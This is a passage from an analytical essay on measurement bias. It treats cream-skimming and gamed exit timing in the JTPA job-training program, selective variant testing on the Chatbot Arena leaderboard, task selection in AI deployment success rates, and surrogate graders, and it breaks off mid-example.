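Caseworkers also probably gave up little impact by choosing people for the score, because they could not tell who would benefit. Heckman and colleagues note that Bell and Orr (2002) found caseworkers unable to predict this in the home health aide program, and that Lechner and Smith (2007) found the same among Swiss caseworkers. This isn't surprising, because caseworkers seldom learn even what happened to the people they served.

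### A loss that participants' data conceal

Heckman and colleagues use an invented example to show how much could be lost if staff did know who would benefit. A center offers one classroom course and has room for half its applicants. The applicants differ in two ways, which makes four equally common types. Some get along with the instructor and therefore learn more. Some take the first job they find after the course, which gives the center a good score, while others search longer for better pay.

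| Type of applicant | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets along with the instructor, takes the first job | 100 | 50 |
| Gets along with the instructor, searches longer | 120 | 20 |
| Doesn't get along with the instructor, takes the first job | 50 | 50 |
| Doesn't get along with the instructor, searches longer | 80 | 10 |

Staff who care only about impact will admit the people who get along with the instructor, for an average impact of (100 + 120) / 2 = 110. If they care only about the score, they will skim by admitting the people who take the first job, and the average impact will fall by 35 units to (100 + 50) / 2 = 75.

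An evaluator with data on all the applicants would have a warning, because the correlation between score and impact is about −0.37. But the participants all have a score of 50, although their impacts are 100 or 50. An evaluator who studies only participants will therefore find no relationship between score and impact, and may conclude that selection did no harm.

The loss of 35 also depends on how well staff can predict impact. The average of 110 assumes that they know in advance who will get along with the instructor. If they don't, and would have admitted people more or less at random without a performance standard, the average impact would have been 87.5, and skimming lowers it by only 12.5. That loss comes from the negative correlation between score and impact among applicants, and it would shrink toward zero if the two were unrelated.

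The JTPA experiment covered only accepted applicants, so it can't rule out a larger loss from turning other people away. However, the studies of caseworkers' forecasts make a very large loss less likely.

Standards can also reduce impact without changing who gets in. In the earlier example of two groups and two services, moving group A from classroom training to help with job search lowers the impact on each member by 60 units. If the groups are the same size, the average score still rises from 30 to 40.

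To detect this loss, an evaluator would need to know which services these people received before the standards took effect, or which services similar people receive at a center without such standards. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would not reveal it, because the center serves the same people with or without the standards.

Data on accepted cases cannot show how much impact was lost through selection, because the lost gains would have gone to people the center turned away or come from services it stopped providing. An evaluator therefore needs records of everyone who applied and, to measure the lost impact, a lottery held before staff make their choices. The same limit applies to an AI agent's success rate when users decide which tasks to give it.

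### Fairness is a separate question

Skimming can be unfair even if it loses little efficiency. Suppose two applicants would earn $15,000 and $3,000 without training, and training would add $800 to either one's earnings. A center that always chose the higher earner would serve people who could benefit, but not those most in need, whom Congress also meant JTPA to reach.

If skimming hardly affects total gains, efficiency is also a weak justification for it. Heckman and colleagues conclude that a center could concentrate on the applicants hardest to help with at most a modest loss in efficiency. The exception may be the bottom fifth of women, whose estimated gain over the first 18 months was zero.

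The choice was also among people who were nearly all poor. About 93 percent of participants in the 1991 program year qualified because they were economically disadvantaged, so even the applicants critics called the cream were rarely well off. Deciding how far to favor the neediest among them means deciding whom the program is for, and a government can write that decision into its rules by paying extra for hard cases.

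## Check what was reported and what was left out

A training center could have raised its score even if it had admitted applicants by lottery, because it chose the day each trainee officially left the program. JTPA's main early measures counted jobs and wages on that day. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied how centers used this freedom and whether doing so harmed the training.

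### How centers timed exits

A center had up to 90 days after the end of training to record an exit. To get the highest score, it would immediately record the exits of people who already had jobs, before they could lose them. For everyone else, it would wait until they found work, or until day 90 if they didn't.

In a chapter of the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the employment rate at exit from 47.0 percent to 58.3 percent. Almost a fifth of the reported rate therefore came from waiting. The reports were truthful, since each of these people had a job on the day of exit. But some unemployed people find work within 90 days without help, and about a quarter of those with a job at exit no longer held it three months later.

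Waiting also left each center with people who had finished training but had no job. When the program year ended in June, the center had to decide how many of them to release. Suppose its standard is 55 percent, it has recorded 100 exits so far, and 20 people are waiting.

| Exits with a job so far | Rate if all 20 leave now | Best choice for the center |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 58% | Release all 20, because the award is safe |
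| 60 of 100 | 50% | Release 9, which keeps the rate at 55%, and hold 11 until next year |
| 50 of 100 | 42% | Release all 20, because the award is already lost |

The 9 in the middle row is the number of exits with jobs divided by the standard, minus the exits so far: 60 / 0.55 − 100 ≈ 9. In the bottom row, the center gives up on meeting the standard this year and starts the next year without a backlog.

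Courty and Marschke looked for this behavior in the dates recorded for the National JTPA Study. After training ended, centers kept unemployed people enrolled longer than employed ones. They kept the unemployed for less time if training had ended in the last three months of the program year, and for even less if the center was also far above or far below its standard. Slow paperwork could explain a delay, but not why its length depended on how far the center was from its standard.

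Wages show a similar pattern. When trainees changed employers within the 90 days, centers were more likely to record the exit during the first job if the second one paid less.

Courty and Marschke found that the timing of exits also did harm, which the government could not have corrected by discounting every center's rate. Training raised earnings less at the centers that timed exits more. It also raised earnings less for people who were in training in June, and centers were more likely to cut training short that month. They conclude that staff spent time on year-end exits that they would otherwise have spent on training.

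The comparison between centers is open to doubt because a badly run center might both choose the timing of more exits and train people worse. Bad management is harder to use as an explanation for the June results, since every center goes through June, but people who train in summer may differ from those who train in winter.

### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

AI companies face a similar temptation when they can test several models and choose which score to make public. The best-documented dispute over this practice involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

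The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in two-thirds of their contests and B beats C in two-thirds of theirs, strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit the results. A should beat C in 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 percent of contests, even if no recorded contest paired them.

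The published scores use a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of contests, and a 10-point lead means winning 51 percent. The operators can also adjust the scores for answer style.

The method assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample of its performance. This assumption is false if a company tests many versions and publishes only the one that did best.

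### The case against the leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies were doing this. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team assembled records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private tests, they also collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. This method is approximate because models can answer wrongly.

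They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Providers received the results privately and did not have to publish them.

In a simulation, testing ten variants instead of one raised the best score by about 100 points. The paper also reports two live tests. In the first, two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. In the second, two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

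Singh and colleagues also complain that providers have unequal access to data. Providers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, so they collect more if they have more models on the site or their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

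To estimate how much such data help, the researchers trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with an AI model as judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of its contests against a Llama model, and the version with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same two versions scored 66.5 and 65.9 percent. Training on Arena data improved the model's performance on Arena's kind of prompt without making it better in general.

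Singh and colleagues found that the operators had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in the contests, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because visitors' prompts change over time. The share in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent between April 2023 and January 2025. If a model that is good at other languages is removed early, its rating doesn't reflect the later prompts that would have favored it, and its old results still affect the ratings of its former opponents. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

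### How much choosing the best adds

Suppose a provider tests N variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. The typical size of that error is the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that all N of them fall below z standard errors is Φ(z)ᴺ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single one does. The average of the largest error, in standard errors, is therefore

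∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the normal density. For N = 10 this equals about 1.54, so the best of ten equally good variants will on average score 1.54 standard errors above its true rating.

In points, the standard error for a model that wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established ratings is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

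| Equally good variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Luck alone therefore adds about 10 to 20 points, far less than 100. For luck to add 100 points with ten variants, the standard error would have to be 65 points, meaning each variant had received only about 30 votes.

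The simulation by Singh and colleagues reached 100 points in another way. They drew the variants' true ratings from a normal distribution and picked the highest, so the winning variant really was better than the average one, as judged by Arena's voters. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that the true ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points. The simulation therefore shows how much a provider could gain by finding a better variant, whereas the paper's mathematical argument concerns random error.

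A winner's lead is usually partly real and partly luck. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the measurements have a standard error of σ, the best of ten will score 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average variant, and on average a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. If τ and σ are both 10 points, the winner leads by 22 points, of which 11 are real. If τ is 20 and σ is still 10, it leads by 34, of which about 28 are real. Inflation makes up the largest share of the lead when a provider submits many near-copies of the same model, because τ is then small.

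Even a real lead may be of little use to a buyer, because a provider can tune one variant to please Arena's voters and release a different one. In April 2025, Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

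### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these charges. It says the 100-point figure depends entirely on a variance that the critics chose and has nothing to do with actual Arena results. LMArena estimates that a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so LMArena is right that luck adds much less than 100 points.

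They also argue that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It does, but the speed depends on how many old votes remain in the calculation. If the model starts with 3,000 votes and a bias of 11 points, another 3,000 votes will halve the bias. Bringing it down to 1 point will take about 27,000 more, and press coverage of the launch is likely to be over by then.

The operators point out that the critics reported the identical copies' scores without their margins of error, which were 27 points either way for one score and about 20 for the other. Two identical models measured that imprecisely would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable and doesn't suggest that the site rated the copies unfairly. But a provider that publishes the higher of two such scores still gains several places by luck, so the complaint about selection remains. If the scores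 of the two different versions were about as precise, the 38-point gap between them is probably partly real.

The operators deny that they favored large companies. They say that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. They say they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. They also deny that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules in March 2024 under which it would test unreleased models anonymously, share the results privately and let the provider withdraw. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules had been unclear on this key point.

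The operators put open models' share of the data at 40.9 percent and accuse the critics of counting only 8.8 percent. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In the revised paper, open-weight models have 29.7 percent and fully open-source models another 8.9, for a total of 38.6 percent. The operators say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. They also object that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the gain from training on Arena data may not carry over to the leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

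Their most important argument is that private testing is useful because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model, and users benefit if the company releases it. The mathematics supports this wherever the variants really differ. But a company can get this benefit without publishing the score it used to choose the model.

### The rules in late 2026

The operators have since changed some of the rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 they began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in. LMArena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and only for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The adopted rule covers every model tested this way but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

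Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows a provider to test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw any variant. The April 30, 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had the same rules on these points. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard, and they must stay available for at least 30 days. A provider that previews a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the previewed one. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

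Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to cap the number each provider could test, for example at three at a time. Arena has made neither change. The policy does not require providers to disclose how many variants they tried. The total may be large, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public ones.

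Arena now also shows a range of possible ranks beside each model, based on the margins of error. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B would have appeared as tied. The range helps readers avoid making too much of a small lead, but it does not correct for selection. When a provider tests one model, the 95 percent margin lies entirely above the true rating 2.5 percent of the time. When it tests ten equally good variants and publishes the highest-scoring one, this happens 22 percent of the time, and with 27 variants about half the time.

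### Registers, re-tests and fixed dates

Anyone who relies on a published score should ask for a register of all submissions. The operator would record each submission before anyone sees its result, then publish all the scores when the provider releases a model, with code names to protect unreleased products if needed. The full list of scores is more useful than a count of submissions because it lets readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If ten scores vary no more than expected from their standard errors, the winner's lead is probably luck.

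The register does not need to cover tests that a company runs in-house on other data. These tests may help the company find a better model, but they can't inflate its Arena score by luck, because their errors are independent of the errors in the new Arena votes.

In job training, a register would have to begin with the first service a person receives. Some JTPA centers helped people informally and enrolled them only once they had found a job, so a register that began at enrollment would miss those who never found one.

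Re-testing the winner removes the luck altogether. The provider chooses its variant, the operator discards the votes that went into the choice, and new voters rate the model that the public will get. The operator must publish the new score whatever it is, since a provider that could ask for another re-test would be choosing the best of several again. About 3,000 votes would bring the standard error down to 6 points. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1. A re-test doesn't remove an advantage gained by training on Arena's prompts or tuning a model to its voters' tastes, because the new voters will reward these too.

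Fixed reporting dates address the problem Courty and Marschke found, that centers chose when to report. If JTPA centers had had to report on the last day of training, they could not have waited for people to find jobs. Centers had more trouble timing the later follow-up measures because staff could not easily predict who would still be working weeks or months after exit. But centers still influenced the exit date, so a date counted from enrollment would be safer. A leaderboard can do the same by setting the number of votes before the test begins. Arena sets only a minimum of 1,000 and continues until the rating settles, though for public models the provider does not decide when that happens.

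When training centers know in advance which day will be checked, they have a reason to focus on that day's result. In the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke cite their own 2007 study, which suggests that centers responded to the 13-week measures with quick help, such as transportation allowances, to keep people in their jobs until the day of the check. Average earnings over a year would be harder to influence this way, but managers would have to wait longer for the result.

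## Read deployment statistics for the choice of tasks

A training center's placement rate covered only the people it enrolled. An AI system's success rate in real use is similarly limited to the tasks people chose to give it. Someone with ten tasks might give an AI agent the four that look suitable and do the other six themselves. If the agent finishes three of the four, its success rate is 75 percent, and nobody learns how it would have done on the other six.

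Unlike a training center, a user gains nothing from a high success rate, but still has good reason to give a model only the tasks it can probably do. This selection becomes a problem when someone uses the success rate to judge what the model could do on other tasks, or how much difference it has made.

### Three time horizons for one model

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates it by giving models a fixed set of tasks and relating their success to the time people need. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a similar estimate from customers' use of Anthropic's Claude models. The sample was a million conversations from the chat site Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's developer interface, which mostly serves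 businesses. The data came from November 2025, when most use involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Source of the tasks | Who chose them | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's fixed set | METR | About 2 hours |
| Anthropic's developer interface | Mostly businesses | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Mostly consumers | About 19 hours |

One of the two reasons Anthropic gives for the differences is that users select tasks that "they're more confident will work." Suppose there are 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and the model can do 20 of them. Users have only a rough idea which 20, so they hand over 15 of those and 10 of the others. The model succeeds at 15 of 25, or 60 percent. On a fixed test with all 100 tasks, it would score 20 percent.

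The other reason is that users can break a long task into steps and correct the model as it goes. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 93 percent of the time. Working alone, it completes the task with probability 0.93¹⁰, or about 48 percent. Now suppose a user checks every step and asks for a second attempt whenever the first is wrong. If the second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, the chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.07², or 99.5 percent, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 95 percent. The success rate doesn't include the time the user spent checking to get this improvement.

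If correction explains most of the gap, a new user who is willing to check the work can expect similar results on similar tasks. But if selection explains most of it, the 19-hour figure is weak evidence about the tasks that users kept for themselves. Businesses using the developer interface tend to hand over whole tasks with little back-and-forth, and their time horizon is much closer to METR's. That is consistent with correction playing a large role on the chat site, but businesses also bring different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correction from the effect of task choice.

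The gap also looks larger in hours than in success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates on the developer interface of roughly 60 percent for tasks under one hour and about 45 percent for tasks over five hours. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which it reaches 50 percent. Suppose success falls by 4 percentage points each time task length doubles, which is roughly consistent with those two figures. Raising success by 10 points at every length would then increase the task length with a 50 percent success rate by two and a half doublings, from 3.5 hours to about 20.

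An error of 10 points in the ratings could have the same effect. Anthropic had Claude read each transcript, judge whether Claude had succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have needed. A transcript may show that a user seemed satisfied, but not whether the user found an error the next day in a spreadsheet Claude made. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures with outside benchmarks and describes them as directionally accurate. That is good enough to show that Claude fails more often on longer tasks, but it is a weak basis for saying at exactly what task length the success rate crosses 50 percent.

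METR's figure is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could explain the gap between 2 hours and 3.5 hours, but not the gap between 2 hours and 19 hours, which is a factor of 9.5.

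The choice of tasks also matters when someone applies a success rate to work that people have not yet given to AI. Anthropic had estimated that widespread adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. After allowing for failures, it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai and 1.0 using those from the developer interface. These estimates could still be too high if AI succeeds less often on the tasks people have not yet given it. They could also be too low, because Anthropic released a stronger model soon after it collected the data.

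### Why experienced users succeed more often

Success rates also depend on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) used data from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again as judged by Claude.

Part of this gap came from differences in the tasks users brought. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow category of request, such as financial analysis of specific companies, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

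The remaining gap may mean that people learn to use Claude better with practice. But Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. The second possibility could produce a 5-point gap without anyone learning anything. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom half succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and half in 60 percent, for an average of 70. Six months later, 45 of the first group are still using the model but only 15 of the second. The average among those who remain is

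(45 × 80 + 15 × 60) / 60 = 75 percent.

New users, who come from the same mixture, still average 70.

Comparing people within the same category of request doesn't rule this out, because the people who stay may be better at that kind of work. Tasks within a category can also differ. Financial analysis of a company could mean calculating one ratio or building a full valuation, and experienced users may know which of these to ask for.

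A better test would follow people from the day they sign up, including those who later leave. If the people who stay were already succeeding more often in their first week than those who left, departures explain at least part of the gap. If their success rate rises more over six months than the rate among brand-new users does, learning becomes a more likely explanation. The comparison is necessary because the models improve over the same period.

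### A success rate that doubled

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the coding agents used by the company's own researchers complete delegated tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
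|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting only unaided successes removes the effect of step-by-step correction, which can be large. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Selection remains a possible explanation for the rise in the share of tasks that agents finish. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents, so the rise does not isolate a change in capability. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, says more definitely that "the mix of tasks researchers delegate to coding agents is changing." The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both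 explain the improvement.

Sorting tasks by length deals with only part of the problem, because two tasks of three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose agents complete 60 percent of the easy tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and 10 percent of the hard ones, and that these rates never change. In March, 26 percent of the tasks that researchers hand over are easy. The overall success rate is

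0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 10 = 23 percent.

By October, researchers have learned what the agents are good at, and 72 percent of the tasks they hand over are easy. The overall rate is now

0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 percent.

Success has doubled with no better model.

The whole rise is unlikely to have happened this way. The share of easy tasks would have had to nearly triple in seven months, with a similar change among the longer tasks. But OpenAI's figures are consistent with a substantial effect. Between August 1 and October 18, the agents' estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. At those rates, moving 43 percent of all tasks from the second kind of work to the first would raise the overall rate by 23 points, and moving 10 percent would raise it by about 5.

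There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. OpenAI found that agents' work on monitoring runs grew notably between January and August, though their other work grew too. It measured the work by how much text the agents processed across tasks of all lengths, so we can't tell from this finding how the mix changed within the two-to-four-hour band.

Tests that don't depend on researchers' choices also suggest that the models improved. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and reached the conclusion in their title, though they add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The rise at OpenAI is probably due largely to better models and partly to a change in the tasks. To separate the two effects, we would need each task type's success rate and share of all tasks in both months.

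### How to split the change

With those figures, the calculation is short. The overall success rate is the sum, over all types of task, of each type's share multiplied by its success rate. A change in the overall rate therefore has two parts:

- the mix part, which is the change in each type's share multiplied by the average of its two success rates, added up over all types;
- the within-type part, which is the change in each type's success rate multiplied by the average of its two shares, added up in the same way.

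The two parts always add up to the whole change. In the invented example below, both the shares and the success rates change.

| Type of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 26% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Hard | 74% | 10% | 50% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

The share of easy tasks rises by 24 points, and the share of hard tasks falls by the same amount. The average success rates are 65 percent for easy tasks and 16 percent for hard ones, so the mix part is 0.24 × (65 − 16), or about 11.8 points. The success rate rises by 10 points for easy tasks and 12 points for hard ones, and their average shares are 38 percent and 62 percent, so the within-type part is 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 12, or about 11.2 points. About half of the 23-point rise came from the choice of tasks.

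The mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose researchers come to trust their agents and give them harder work, so the share of easy tasks falls from 72 percent to 26 percent. Success on easy tasks rises from 60 percent to 75 percent, and success on hard ones from 10 percent to 25 percent. The overall rate still falls from 46 percent to 38 percent, although the agents have become better at both kinds of task. This is a realistic concern, since the September report describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found a similar trend among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. During the first half of 2026, the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

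If researchers start to choose the easier tasks within the hard group, the calculation will credit the within-type part with a gain that came from selection. Narrower types reduce this error, but each contains fewer tasks, so its success rate is noisier. The analyst should also assign the types from the original request, before anyone knows the result. A model that reads the whole transcript may classify a task as easy because the agent finished it quickly.

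Even when calculated correctly, the within-type part includes the effects of better instructions from users, better software around the model, and more computing time per task, as well as changes in the model itself.

The unit of counting can also change. According to *Learning curves*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, splits its work into smaller calls to the developer interface, which Anthropic's analysis labels as separate tasks. As more people use the tool, the data will contain more small tasks even if nobody's work has changed. The mix of tasks can also shift for reasons unrelated to AI. Coursework fell from 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

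For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify task outcomes and excluded the tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. An improvement of a few points could therefore come from a change in which outcomes the agent labels unclear. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures do not form one series.

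A company with good records can avoid much of this difficulty by repeating old tasks. It would save a random sample of the March requests and the files the agent had to work on, then give them to the October agent. Because the tasks are the same, any change in success would come from the agent and its software. A training center can't do this because it can't return last year's trainees to how they were before the program. Repeating tasks works best when the agent needs no further help from the user, and the company must make sure that the October model did not learn the answers in training.

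### Volume measures use

Some deployment statistics don't count successes. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. This shows that Anthropic's engineers rely heavily on Claude, but it doesn't show how much more they get done because of it.

Suppose a team that used to write 100 units of code a week by hand now writes 10, and AI writes the other 90. The AI share is 90 percent and total output is unchanged, although the engineers may have saved time. A second team still writes 100 units by hand, and AI adds 900. Its AI share is also 90 percent, but it produces ten times as much code as before. The share is the same for both teams because it doesn't compare their output with what they would have produced without AI. Even the second team may not have achieved ten times as much, since some of the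 extra code may be unnecessary or need repair.

Anthropic also publishes a broader measure, under which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI explains that the index weights tasks by the time a person would need. This is an improvement on counting code, but the index still measures a share of the work done and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

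Agent workdays have a different weakness, because they measure an input. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. An agent that takes twice as long on the same task doubles its contribution to this figure, much as a slower course adds to the hours trainees spend in class. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

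Spending figures also depend on prices. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. OpenAI said that such an increase can reflect more activity, but also a move to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. The amount of text that agents produce does not depend on prices, but it has the same weakness as agent time. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, which does not mean that the researcher became 50 times as productive.

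OpenAI acknowledges the problem, describing the amount of code as "relatively easy to gather, but hard to interpret." A less impressive-looking statistic comes closer to measuring impact: the number of posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, which has fallen. Attendance at several teams' help sessions also declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. These figures measure work that people used to do for one another, so the earlier level gives a rough idea of what would have happened without agents. The comparison is rough because better infrastructure could also have reduced the need for help. OpenAI checked whether the missing questions had moved to another human-run support channel, and knows of none that took them over.

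## Test whether a grader's score stands for the result wanted

When every AI system gets the same tasks, nobody can raise a success rate by choosing easier ones, but the grader can still mark tasks incorrectly. Anthropic and OpenAI both had an AI model decide whether their systems had done what users asked, and most benchmarks rely on a test suite or a model judge. These graders are proxies for results such as code that a project would keep or medical advice that a doctor would approve. Before relying on a grader, an evaluator needs to know whether changes that raise the score also improve the result.

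### When a proxy can replace the result

Medical researchers often face this problem because survival takes years to observe, so they measure something quicker, such as the size of a tumor. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a standard for such substitutes, which researchers call surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a measure for which a test of whether a treatment has any effect would also be a valid test for the true result. His main condition is that once we know the proxy, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the result. For a result Y, a proxy S and a treatment W,

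P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

If the treatment is a new coding model, its code that passes the tests must be as likely to be usable as the old model's passing code. Whether a proxy meets this condition therefore depends on the treatment too. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* warns that a marker that meets Prentice's criteria for one intervention may fail them for another.

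One short-run measure will rarely capture a treatment's whole effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their index is the long-run result that one would predict from a person's short-run measures and background. A treatment's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the long-run result under three assumptions:

- Treatment is random, or as good as random among people with the same background.
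- The short-run measures meet Prentice's condition.
- The link between short-run measures and long-run results is the same in the experiment as in the data used to estimate it.

They tried this on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and predicted them using the link between early and later results at the other three sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they came close to the program's actual effect over nine years. For average employment, their estimate also had a standard error 35 percent smaller than an estimate made from the full nine years of results.

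This success is consistent with the failure of JTPA's short-run measures. JTPA's standards used only participants' early outcomes, while the California estimate compared the early outcomes of people in the program with those of a control group. A short-run impact can predict a long-run impact even where a short-run outcome does not. The California estimate also covered six quarters, much longer than the 13 weeks JTPA used.

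To test Prentice's condition, researchers need data that include both the treatment and the long-run result, but they had hoped to use surrogates instead of such data. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogates that have already matched long-run results in several studies. AI evaluators have no such library for most graders.

### A higher score and a worse result

Suppose a company replaces its coding model and gives the old and new models the same 100 tasks. The company wants usable code, and it uses passing the tests as a proxy.

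| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 50 | 70 |
| Usable, among those that pass | 40 (80%) | 35 (50%) |
| Usable, among those that fail | 5 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| Usable in total | 45 | 38 |

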